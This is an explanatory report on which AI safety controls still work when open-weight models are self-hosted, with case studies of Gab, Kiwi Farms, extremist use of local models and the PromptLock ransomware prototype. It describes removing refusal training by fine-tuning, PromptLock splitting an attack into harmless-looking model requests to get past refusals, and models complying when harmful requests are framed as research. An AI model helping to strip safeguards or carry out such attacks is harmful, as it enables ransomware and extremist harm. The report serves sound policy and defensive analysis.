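# Which AI safety controls still work when people run models on their own servers

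## Hosted and self-hosted software: where each safety control runs

Companies that offer AI models to the public check who opens an account, screen requests and answers, keep records of use and ban people who break the rules. Most of these safety controls run on the company's own servers, so they act only on what passes through those servers. But anyone can now download many capable models and run them on another machine without using the company's servers. Some controls then stop working, while others still work because they are part of the model or because someone else runs them.

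The *developer* is whoever trained a model or wrote a piece of software, and the *operator* is whoever controls the machine it runs on. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both. *Self-hosting* means running software or a model on a machine that the user owns or rents and administers. The user is then the operator, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists. People have good reasons to self-host. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control. Researchers also need models that they can take apart and study. Another reason is independence. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

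### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped guide, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

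*Inference* is the use of the finished model. A program splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, then does a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights file, a program that can do the arithmetic and enough memory can run the model without the developer.

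*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it for *refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can use the same method to teach the model to stop declining them. Each update of the weights is one fine-tuning step, and researchers count these steps to measure how much retraining a safeguard survives.

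A *hosted model* stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider. Users reach it over a network through an app or an API, which is an interface for requests from other programs. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Bengio and colleagues place models on a scale from closed to open, with positions in between. Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders cannot use, is at the closed end. Anthropic offers Claude 4 through an API, and OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through one without releasing the weights. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Many people call such models "open source", but that term usually implies more than the weights, and most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data or code.

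A model released with open weights can run on a hosting company's servers as well as on a user's own. Kimi K2.5, for example, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, lists a version served by the hosting company Fireworks. Anyone using that version is subject to whatever controls Fireworks has put in place, much as with a closed model.

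### One request to a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The service first ties the request to an account. Depending on the provider, opening an account may require only an email address, or it may involve identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" checks. Next, an *external filter*, a program separate from the model, examines the request and can block it before it reaches the model. If the filter misses the request, the model may still decline because of its refusal training. If the model complies, a second external filter examines the answer and can withhold it.

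The remaining controls are slower. The service logs the exchange, and if the provider's staff or automated monitors notice that an account keeps returning to the same subject, the provider can ban it. If the logs show that a certain phrasing gets past the safeguards, the developer can adjust the filters, retrain the model or restore an earlier version, and the change reaches every user at once. In 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model's April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

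Apart from refusal training, everything in this sequence is a *deployment-time control*, a safeguard that acts while the model is in use. None of these controls is reliable alone, so developers combine them, a strategy known as defence in depth. Combinations can still fail. In a November 2025 update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, the use of inputs written to circumvent a model's safeguards. Hosting therefore does not make a model safe, but it gives the developer a chance to notice a failure and respond to it.

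### The same request on the user's own machine

Ollama is a free program commonly used to run models at home. It downloads open-weight models, stores them on the user's disk, runs them and lets other programs call them. Pozo Ramos explains in *How to Use Ollama to Run Large Language Models Locally* that it requires no API key or cloud service. Its developer, a company also called Ollama, says it does not see users' prompts when the model runs locally. By default, the program accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. The company also offers some models on its own servers, but users can switch that feature off.

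When the model runs on a user's own server, a request for ransomware passes through far fewer controls. There is no account check, because Ollama requires a sign-in only to publish a model, fetch a private one or use the company's cloud. The input filter is optional. Several developers publish filter models for their open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A firm that runs a customer-service bot has good reason to install one, but someone who wants ransomware doesn't.

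The model's refusal behavior is in the downloaded weights, so an unmodified model may well still decline a request, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove that behavior. The output filter is optional, like the input filter. Logging is also optional, and any log is stored on the user's own disk, where the developer cannot read it. The developer cannot ban the user because there is no account to close.

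The later patch is also optional. The developer can publish a corrected model, but the user decides whether to download it. On Macs and Windows machines, Ollama downloads updates automatically, but these update the Ollama program and leave the model on the disk unchanged.

Before running the model, the user most likely downloaded it from a *model hub*, a website such as Hugging Face that offers models for download. A model hub is a *chokepoint*, a service that the operator still depends on and that can refuse to serve them. Other chokepoints include web hosts, domain registrars and app stores.

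| Control | Where it runs | Who can switch it off | Can anyone update it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check, ban | The host's servers | The host | Yes, for all users at once |
| Input and output filters of a hosted service | The host's servers | The host | Yes, for all users at once |
| Usage log of a hosted service | The host's servers | The host | Yes, for all users at once |
| Filter model published with an open-weight model | The operator's machine, if installed | The operator | Only if the operator installs the new version |
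| Refusal training | In the weights | Whoever can change the weights: the developer if the model is closed, any operator if it is open-weight | In a closed model, yes. In a downloaded one, only if the operator fetches a new version |
| Training-data filtering (leaving a dangerous subject out of the training material) | Before release, with its effect in the weights | Nobody directly, though an operator can try to teach the model what is missing | Only through a new model |
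| Removal from a model hub | The hub's servers | The hub | Yes, for future downloads. Existing copies remain |

### What changes when the weights are public

A filter on a self-hosted model works only if the operator chooses to run it. The filter and the model are separate programs on the operator's own machine, so the operator can run the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues think such tools are well worth releasing alongside open-weight models, but they also call them "trivial" for users to disable.

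Safeguards built into a model's weights are vulnerable to *tampering*, which means changing the weights or the model's internal activity so that the safeguards stop working. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make this take a lot of work. The amount of effort required is the model's *tamper resistance*. Casper and colleagues also write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes.

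Bengio and colleagues observe in the 2026 report that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is about highly motivated malicious actors. This is only partly reassuring, because once one skilled person removes the safeguards and uploads the modified model, everyone else can download it.

Developers have published little about how they prepare for this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of open-weight model families released in 2025, taking the most downloaded family from each of ten organisations. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI, with its open-weight model gpt-oss, had reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. Developers may have done work they did not report, as Casper and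 colleagues caution, but outsiders have little to check.

The third difference is that nobody can recall a downloaded copy. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update because every user reached the model through OpenAI. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. But a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

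Harm from self-hosted models is hard to measure as well as prevent. Without logs, a developer cannot tell how many people use a model or what they use it for. Evidence of misuse therefore tends to come from people who happen to encounter the results, and it is patchier than the evidence about hosted services.

What happens on other people's computers can also put hosted models at risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because they can probe it without anyone watching. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could also remove the safeguards from a model more capable than most of those available for download. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

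### How far behind the downloadable models are

How much this matters depends on what downloadable models can do. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real gap larger.

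The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On these figures, a control that exists only on a developer's servers restricts access to a given level of ability for three to seven months, until an open-weight model of similar ability is available without that control.

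Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. In an example from Ollama's documentation, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights takes up 42 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers can spare. At the same ratio, Amazon Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion weights, would need about 660 gigabytes. Few individuals own such a machine, so self-hosting the strongest models will often mean renting one, and the company that rents it out becomes another chokepoint. Smaller models fit on ordinary hardware but are less capable.

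Bengio and colleagues describe one way to assess whether a particular release makes the world more dangerous, which is to consider its *marginal risk*, or how much it adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technology. They point out that many small additions can each look acceptable and still add up to a large increase in risk.

In each case, one has to establish which controls depend on the model's host, which work only if they are in the weights, and which act from elsewhere, such as a model hub, a web host or the hardware.

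## Extremist communities on their own servers: Gab and Kiwi Farms

Online communities were moving onto their own servers long before anyone could download a capable language model. Extremist groups have a particular reason to move, because the large social networks delete their posts and close their accounts. Those networks' moderators have no control over a site that a group runs itself, but the group still depends on other companies to make the site available to the public. Two cases illustrate how much those companies can do. In 2019, the social network Gab switched to its own copy of someone else's free software. In 2022, a series of internet companies tried to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline.

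### Gab's copy of Mastodon

Gab is one of the "alt-tech" networks, which took in far-right users after established platforms had banned them. In October 2018, a gunman announced on Gab that he was about to attack a Pittsburgh synagogue, where he killed eleven people. Many technology companies then stopped doing business with Gab, according to *The Hydra on the Web* (Gerster, Arcostanzo et al., 2023), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. Google and Apple also kept Gab's app out of their stores, so its users had no convenient way to reach it by phone.

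Gab's solution was Mastodon, a free program for running a social network similar to Twitter. Gab copied the code and developed its own version, called a *fork*. It announced the plan in May 2019 and completed the move on 4 July, according to the Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*.

Mastodon runs on independent servers that exchange posts, an arrangement called *federation*. Anyone can install the program on a server, open accounts there for other people and set the rules. The servers communicate through a shared standard called ActivityPub, much as email providers exchange mail. When a user of server A follows someone on server B, server A sends a request to server B. If server B accepts, it sends that person's new posts to server A, where the user can read them without opening a second account. Replies go back by the same route.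 The network of connected servers is called the fediverse.

Federation also gave Gab's users a way to reach it through phone apps. All Mastodon servers accept the same commands from apps, so an app that works with one server generally works with the rest. Gab's users could log in through Mastodon apps that Apple and Google had already approved, so Gab didn't need an app of its own. Gab openly stated this motive, announcing that the move would get it into the app stores "whether Apple and Google like it or not" (quoted in *Gab Will Become a Mastodon Fork*, 2019).

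Mastodon's founder did not want Gab as a user but could not refuse it. Rochko (2019) explained in *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* that the project gave up the ability to choose its users when it published the program under a free-software licence, the AGPLv3. The licence lets anyone run and modify the program for any purpose, provided they keep their version under the same licence and make their modifications public. It sets no conditions on what people post, and the permission cannot be withdrawn from anyone who follows its terms.

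The project could enforce those terms, but this gave it power only over Gab's code. After a security breach in early 2021, Gab took its public code offline and offered to send it by email. It then posted a password-protected archive, which it didn't update for seven months even though the site kept changing. Mastodon's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter on 21 October 2021, and Gab updated the archive the same day. Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, also used Mastodon's code. It published its source code after a threat of legal action, as Gerster and colleagues report, and both networks stayed online.

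The breach also illustrates a drawback of self-hosting. Operators who no longer depend on the developer have to maintain the software themselves. Rochko thinks the breach probably happened because Gab had altered the code and failed to add important security fixes that Mastodon had released.

### How other servers and app makers responded

Other servers in the fediverse could refuse to connect to Gab, which is called *defederation*. When an administrator adds Gab's address to a server's block list, that server stops exchanging posts with Gab. Mastodon's own server, mastodon.social, blocked Gab, and many others did the same. The Mastodon project also began promoting only servers that commit to opposing racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. Some administrators went further and blocked any server that had not blocked Gab. F-Droid, an app store for free Android software, had an account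 on a server with that rule, according to F-Droid's *Recent events on the forum*.

App makers disagreed about whether to block Gab. Gerster and colleagues count at least four Mastodon apps for Android or iOS that blocked it, while other developers thought that excluding particular servers went against the purpose of the fediverse. F-Droid carried both kinds of app as long as they did not actively promote Gab, but decided not to accept an app from Gab itself.

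Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) described the federated model that month as "somewhat resilient so far". That seems fair for the fediverse, whose users could avoid Gab without leaving the network. The effect on Gab is harder to judge, because neither Rochko nor Techdirt measured how many readers it lost. But Gab had not been connected to other Mastodon servers before July 2019, so blocking mostly denied it a new audience and some of the phone access it had hoped for. Gab kept its existing accounts, domain and servers, and it was still running when Mastodon's lawyers wrote to it more than two years later.

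Defederation works better when extremists use other people's servers. In 2014, Islamic State supporters moved to Diaspora, a federated alternative to Facebook, after larger platforms had blocked them. Diaspora's developers could not delete anything on servers they did not run, so they compiled a list of Islamic State accounts and sent it to those servers' administrators. All the major servers they contacted blocked the accounts. Gab ran its own server, so no other administrator could close an account there. Truth Social switched federation off, so other servers had nothing to block.

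### The companies behind a self-hosted forum

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass individuals, many of them transgender, autistic or disabled. They publish their targets' addresses and contact their families and employers. Some of the people they targeted have killed themselves. The forum did not depend on other servers for its audience, so pressure had to come from the companies that any public website needs to stay reachable.

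A website depends on several firms to stay online, and each is a chokepoint. A registrar keeps its domain name working, a hosting firm or data centre houses its machines, and network operators carry its traffic. A site with enemies also needs a firm such as Cloudflare to protect it from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers at once send more requests than the site can answer. The protection firm receives the traffic first, filters out the attack requests and hides the server's real address.

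Most websites get all of these services from three to five providers at most, according to *Reverse engineering hate*, a presentation by Fong-Jones (2023) on behalf of the campaign group End Kiwi Farms. Kiwi Farms came to buy each component separately, sometimes through shell companies. In November 2022, one company handled its domain name, two others housed its physical servers, several defended it against large attacks, and it screened visitors with its own software. Even though it was self-hosted, the forum therefore depended on more companies than an ordinary site does. When one of them dropped it, however, the operator had to replace only that part.

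Companies had been dropping Kiwi Farms for years without much effect. Google's advertising service, Mastercard, Visa and PayPal had all banned it by the end of 2016. In 2021, the registrar DreamHost ended its service and gave the forum 14 days to find a new registrar. Later that year, XenForo, the company that makes the forum's software, revoked its licence. XenForo could do this because its software is proprietary, whereas Mastodon's developers had given up that power. But the forum's operators already had a working copy and maintained it themselves from then on. Once someone has installed a program, whether the developer can revoke the licence may matter less than it seems.

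### The campaign of 2022

In August 2022, a forum member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders and was planning more. Making a false report that sends armed police to someone's home is known as swatting. The activist responded on 22 August with a Twitter campaign urging companies, especially Cloudflare, to drop the forum.

Cloudflare at first refused to stop protecting Kiwi Farms. It argued that a company like it should act on a court order, not popular opinion, and that withdrawing protection would only slow the forum down. On 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began, it withdrew protection, saying that there was an immediate threat to human life and that the legal process was too slow to deal with it. Other companies then stopped serving the forum too.

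| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare ends its DDoS protection | Activity falls by about 20%, but a Russian address still works |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, the Russian firm that replaced Cloudflare, also withdraws | The Russian address goes down and visitors try other addresses |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the next protection firm, and the provider of the forum's ".top" address withdraw | By 18 September every address is unreachable, including the one on the dark web, and posting stops for a week |
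| 27 September | The operator gets the forum back online | It runs for about a month |
| 23 October | Zayo, one of about 15 top-level network operators in the world, blocks it | Posting stops for another week |
| 30 October | The operator routes traffic through other networks | The forum stays up, apart from attacks and a block in December |

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured what this achieved. They had been collecting the forum's public posts for years and had 10.1 million, written by about 59,200 active users between January 2013 and the end of 2022. To see where people went during the outages, they added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels and 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They also used estimates by the analytics company Similarweb of visits to the forum's six main addresses from July to December 2022. They compared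 Similarweb's estimates with their own traffic records and found that it undercounted visits but followed the trends well.

After Cloudflare's announcement, worldwide searches for the forum's name rose sevenfold, and visits jumped before falling sharply a few days later. As each address failed, visitors moved to the next. When all of them were down, members talked on Telegram. On some days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Few people seem to have moved to Lolcow Farm, where the volume of posts did not change significantly.

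Members returned quickly once the forum was back online. By 22 October, less than a month after the first recovery, the main address was again receiving almost all the traffic, although at about half the earlier volume. Posts, threads and active users also settled at about half their previous level by the end of the year. The forum first came back 24 days after Cloudflare withdrew, and from day 57 it stayed online through the end of the study period.

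Before the disruption, about 9% of users had written 80% of the posts. Roughly half of these core members stayed and kept posting almost as often as before, but about 87% of casual users left. The forum also gained nearly 1,500 apparent newcomers. In their first two weeks, their posts scored two to two and a half times higher for toxicity than before on an automated scale, but the scores later fell to the level of the older members.

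### Why the disruption faded

Vu and colleagues found that the campaigners lost interest before the operator did. Tweets about the campaign peaked on 25 August at nearly 900 in a day. A few weeks later there were fewer than 100 a day, and two weeks after that almost none. They did not peak again when the forum went down completely. The activist who had started the campaign declared the forum dead and said she was moving on to another cause.

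The forum's operators posted 107 announcements on Telegram telling members where to find the site and what they were fixing. The owner moved the site to a hosting company he had founded, and when no protection firm would take him as a customer, he built a replacement from open-source software. Because he controlled the server, he had all the old posts and could restore them wherever the site reappeared, whereas a Facebook group has no such backup if Facebook deletes it.

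Several companies were also reluctant to act against the forum. DiamWall, like Cloudflare, said that withdrawing its service would only cause a delay, because the forum could find another provider. Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for dark-web addresses, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It postponed the decision a day later, partly because the forum would have had only one other organisation in the world to turn to for such certificates.

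Police have sometimes shut down criminal sites by arresting their operators, as they did with the drug market Silk Road. That may not have been possible with Kiwi Farms, because its owner publicly condemned swatting and other obvious crimes. Vu and colleagues also doubt that a series of court orders against individual companies would have worked better, since a regulator would need months for steps that the companies took in hours or days.

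Fong-Jones objects that four months was too short to judge a process that takes years, and that the study measured public effort while much of the work was private. By November 2023, 12 volunteers had worked for 16 months and had persuaded or forced 42 providers to drop the forum. This had taken thousands of hours and about £100,000 in legal costs, not counting free legal help. Fong-Jones also suggests that some "newcomers" were old members who had lost their passwords. Vu and colleagues had looked for this by comparing unusual usernames and found 83 likely cases among 1,571 new accounts, though their method would miss anyone who chose a completely different name.

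Later events give some support to the objection about timing. The forum moved mainly to the dark web between May and July 2023, and when it tried to return to the ordinary web in late July, its new address was unstable. Casual users are probably much less likely to visit a site that requires special software. Persistent pressure may therefore have achieved more than the study's main figures suggest, but few campaigns could sustain that much effort against a single website. Nobody has measured whether the pressure reduced harassment. Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harm to victims, and a forum with half the users could still do great damage if the worst members stayed.

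### Chat servers and video sites

The owner of Kiwi Farms was unusually skilled and stubborn. Other extremists have often avoided the work of running a server, even when the software was free. *Migration Moments* (Clifford 2020), a report for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), examined six messaging services that extremists were using or considering as Telegram began to remove them. Two of the services, Riot.im and Rocket.Chat, let people run their own servers. Islamic State supporters had been on Riot.im since 2017, but few hosted their own servers. Most kept their chats on a public server, whose administrators regularly deleted them.

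Rocket.Chat was easier to set up. In December 2018, Islamic State's Nashir News Agency opened channels on a privately run Rocket.Chat server called Techhaven. Within three months, DDoS attacks had made most of the channels unusable. Clifford thought that such disruptions could force groups to keep moving between servers, making Rocket.Chat less useful as a stable base for propaganda. That now looks wrong for Techhaven, which Bolpagni (2025), in *AI-powered Translation*, describes as one of the core platforms of Islamic State's online network, hosted by the group itself and with more than 10,800 users.

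Part of the German-speaking far right has turned to PeerTube, a free program for running a video site like YouTube. While studying far-right and conspiracy channels on Telegram, ISD researchers came across 19 video platforms, eight of which ran on PeerTube. Gerster and colleagues then followed links from 229 such Telegram channels and found 34 PeerTube sites. Some hosted extremist material, while others were open to anyone. Only a site's operator can delete a video from it. If the operator doesn't, the only way to take the video off the site is to switch off the server.

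These sites gained that control but reached a smaller audience. Not everyone who had followed a YouTube channel moved to its PeerTube replacement, and the most-watched videos mostly came from people who were already well known. The far-right and conspiracy sites mainly connected to one another and made up a small part of a network in which the researchers found over 2,300 servers. A few heavily connected sites, including one that followed 1,081 others, linked them to the rest. Administrators could probably cut off much of the extremists' wider reach by blocking those few sites, although the videos would remain on the original servers.

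### Why a private model is harder to reach

In all of these cases, outsiders had some influence because the operator wanted an audience. The site needed a public address so that people could find it, and opponents could attack that address or complain to the companies behind it. Outages then drove away the people who cared least.

A language model running on someone's own computer doesn't need a public address, so it has no domain for a registrar to suspend and no visitors for a DDoS attack to block. If it has only one user, it also has no casual members to lose. Once downloaded, the model can run without an internet connection, so the remaining chokepoints, the model hub and the hardware supplier, mostly matter before then.

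The halving of Kiwi Farms is therefore a poor guide to how much similar pressure could reduce private use of AI. The two cases are alike in that the operator controls the copy. XenForo could not make the forum stop using its software, and the developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position once someone has downloaded the weights. A local model is also easier to keep running, because its user can leave it as it is, whereas the owner of Kiwi Farms had to repair his site under attack for months.

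Chokepoints matter again when someone uses the model's output in public. A person who writes propaganda with a private model still needs readers, so social networks can delete the posts and other servers can refuse to carry them. Chokepoints also matter when someone offers a model with its safeguards removed as a service. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, warns of such a service run from a country with permissive laws. It would need an address, customers and probably a way to take payments, so it would resemble Kiwi Farms much more than a model on a laptop does.

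### Evidence that extremists run their own models

Direct evidence is thin. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke, 2026) comes closest to providing it, with a search for mentions of open models on Islamic State's main Rocket.Chat server as of April 2026. One user recommended locally run chatbots because they would not send questions to OpenAI or other companies "that may report you to the feds", though he noted that some models are trained to refuse questions about bombs. Another said he had used a local model to write code and called the result flawless. These messages show that some supporters understand the appeal of self-hosting, but the claims in them are unverified, and none connects a local model to an attack.

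A better-known case seems to have involved an online service, not a model on the user's own machine. In January 2026, a user of a pro-Islamic State chat room posted what he said was an AI system's answer about the explosives needed to destroy a building in New York. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story about open-weight models with their safeguards removed, lists this among its examples of how people use altered models. But the Counter Extremism Project, which found the post, reports in *Extremist Content Online* (2026) that the user had asked a platform called Uncensored AI, which has free and paid versions. The user also claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making any explosive. The researchers tried to get such instructions from the free version and failed.

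Other reports do not specify where the model ran. In May 2025, a Techhaven user shared an Islamic State video with English subtitles and said the producer had made the subtitles with Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model. Anyone can download Whisper or use it through OpenAI's API, and Bolpagni does not say which the producer did. Two analysts have suggested that an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel may be using open-source AI to modify drones, but Broekaert and Clarke, who report the suggestion, say it needs more evidence.

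In December 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which monitors antisemitism, published a test of 17 models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and concluded that open-source models lacked adequate safeguards against antisemitic and dangerous content. The test shows what an extremist could get from such a model, but not whether extremists run them. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) reports the ADL's results under a picture of extremist AI videos, but those videos came from Sora, OpenAI's hosted video app.

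The documented plots don't establish whether extremists use self-hosted models. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a counter-terrorism organisation, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant for terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley, who directs the organisation, cites the same records but does not identify any case as involving a self-hosted model. Where reports name the tool, it is often a hosted one. For example, when Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in Vienna in April 2025, investigators found ChatGPT logs with violent fantasies and questions about explosives.

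This imbalance may partly reflect how much harder it is to detect the use of private models. Without a provider's logs, a conversation with a private model may come to light only if someone boasts about it or investigators seize the computer. Prosecutions also lag behind events, as Hadley points out, often by months or years. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that self-hosting is rare.

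Still, there are reasons to think that extremists have rarely run their own models so far. One is that they have often chosen convenience over security, as the users of Riot.im did. In June 2025, a magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch advised its readers on using AI safely. It concentrated on cloud chatbots and cautiously recommended Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, as the most secure. Broekaert and Clarke found that the advice showed only a shallow understanding of the technology.

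Another reason is that people with harmful aims can often get help from models whose safeguards are still in place. Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, trying each request once and making no attempt to get around refusals. Hadley reports that about a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models fulfilled 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% when they presented the same requests as research. Two of the models, whose safety training had already been removed, fulfilled 89% and 100% of requests. Someone who can get an answer by claiming to be a researcher has less need to set up their own model, though using an account with a hosted service still leaves a record.

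Hadley expects self-hosting to become more attractive. Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt, and that generative AI will make them more efficient without transforming what they do. Hadley mostly agrees, but thinks these preferences make a stripped open-weight model on private hardware "close to an ideal terrorist technology". His argument is more convincing for small models than for the strongest ones, since he says that an individual could not run a model with 2.8 trillion weights on hardware at home. Broekaert and Clarke argue that terrorists may not need the strongest models, because weaker ones that run locally are good enough for many tasks.

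The experience with Riot.im may also be a poor guide to the future. Running a public chat server takes constant work and attracts attacks, while a program such as Ollama takes much less work to run. If private models become as easy to use as hosted chatbots, extremists will no longer have to give up convenience for secrecy, and outsiders will have even fewer ways to find out how many have switched.

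## PromptLock and malware that calls a language model

Most malware consists of code written before the attack begins. In 2025, security researchers began to find malware that uses a language model to write part of its code during the attack. This malware needs a working connection to a model. A company that hosts the model can see the requests and cut them off, but if the attacker runs the model, defenders have to stop the attack some other way.

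The best-known malware that relies on a self-hosted model turned out to be a university experiment. On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. ESET's researchers had found the files on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files for malware. They had not seen PromptLock used in a real attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished.

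NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, confirmed in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at the university, and his colleagues had built PromptLock. They had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking where it came from. The prototype did not work outside the laboratory, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. On 3 September, ESET added a note to its announcement saying that the researchers had been in touch.

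### How the prototype works

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small program that contains very little attack code. It carries a set of fixed prompts, a component that runs scripts, and the address of a server where Ollama runs a model. The program sends a prompt to the model, receives a script and runs it on the victim's machine. It then sends the result back to the model, which checks whether the script worked and writes a corrected version if it didn't.

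The attack has four stages. The program surveys the machine and lists its files. Next, the model picks the files that look sensitive. It then chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and the program runs the script for that action. Finally, the model writes a ransom note that can mention the victim's files. The attack runs without human involvement once it starts, but the experiment assumed an attacker had already got the program onto the machine. The prototype could not spread to other computers or gain extra privileges.

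Raz and colleagues tested PromptLock with both sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on a Windows PC, a company web server and a small industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each machine, with ten sensitive files hidden in each set. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, identified 69% of the sensitive files, and the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, identified 63%. On the company server, encryption succeeded in 90% of runs with the larger model and 80% with the smaller.

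However, the smaller model's encryption followed the cipher's specification in only one of the eight runs that counted as successful. An attacker could adapt the decryption tool to most of the errors, but a few might have made the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable. Encryption has since been unreliable in a real attack too. Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'*, reports that JadePuffer, an attack run by a language model, lost the data it had encrypted.

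Refusal training was the one AI safety control still in place, because it is in the weights. The larger model often refused to write code that would read out private files, and this step succeeded in only 10% to 40% of its runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model refused less often and succeeded in 90% to 100%. But a refusal at one step did not stop the attack. In one run the team examined closely, the larger model refused to extract the files' contents, which only made the ransom note less personal, and the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files.

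The team had not altered the model's weights or used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each request covered one task and looked like ordinary work, so no single request contained the whole attack. A real attacker could also have fine-tuned the model to refuse less often.

### What self-hosting avoids

Raz and colleagues give two reasons for using open-weight models. Cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may revoke the user's key or suspend the account. An open-weight model also lets anyone with suitable hardware repeat the attack without relying on another company.

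As with any self-hosted model, no provider has a log to examine or an account to close. The infected machine also does not contact a well-known AI service, so a company's security team loses the chance to notice unexpected traffic to one.

The attacker still needs computing power. In the experiments, the model ran on a separate machine with two data-centre graphics cards, each with 45 gigabytes of memory. The three test victims had between 4 and 8 gigabytes of memory, so none of them could realistically have run the smaller model, whose file is about 14 gigabytes. Some descriptions of PromptLock obscure this. ESET wrote that the malware uses gpt-oss-20b "locally", and Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* also refers to locally hosted models, so a reader could easily conclude that the model runs on the victim's computer.

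In a real attack, then, the infected machines would probably have to connect to a server that the attacker owns, rents or has broken into. Defenders can detect and block that connection, and if the server is rented, the hosting company can shut it down.

### What defenders can still detect

The prompts are the most obvious weakness. The model writes new scripts each time, so antivirus software cannot recognise them by comparing them with known samples. Raz and colleagues never got the same code twice, even from identical prompts. But the prompts stay the same, and SonicWall, a security company that analysed PromptLock, found them written into the program file. ESET also published digital fingerprints of seven sample files, but a fingerprint matches only an exact copy. Searching for the wording of the prompts, or for similar text, should catch more variants. Attackers can reword the prompts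 to avoid detection, as malware authors have always done with their code.

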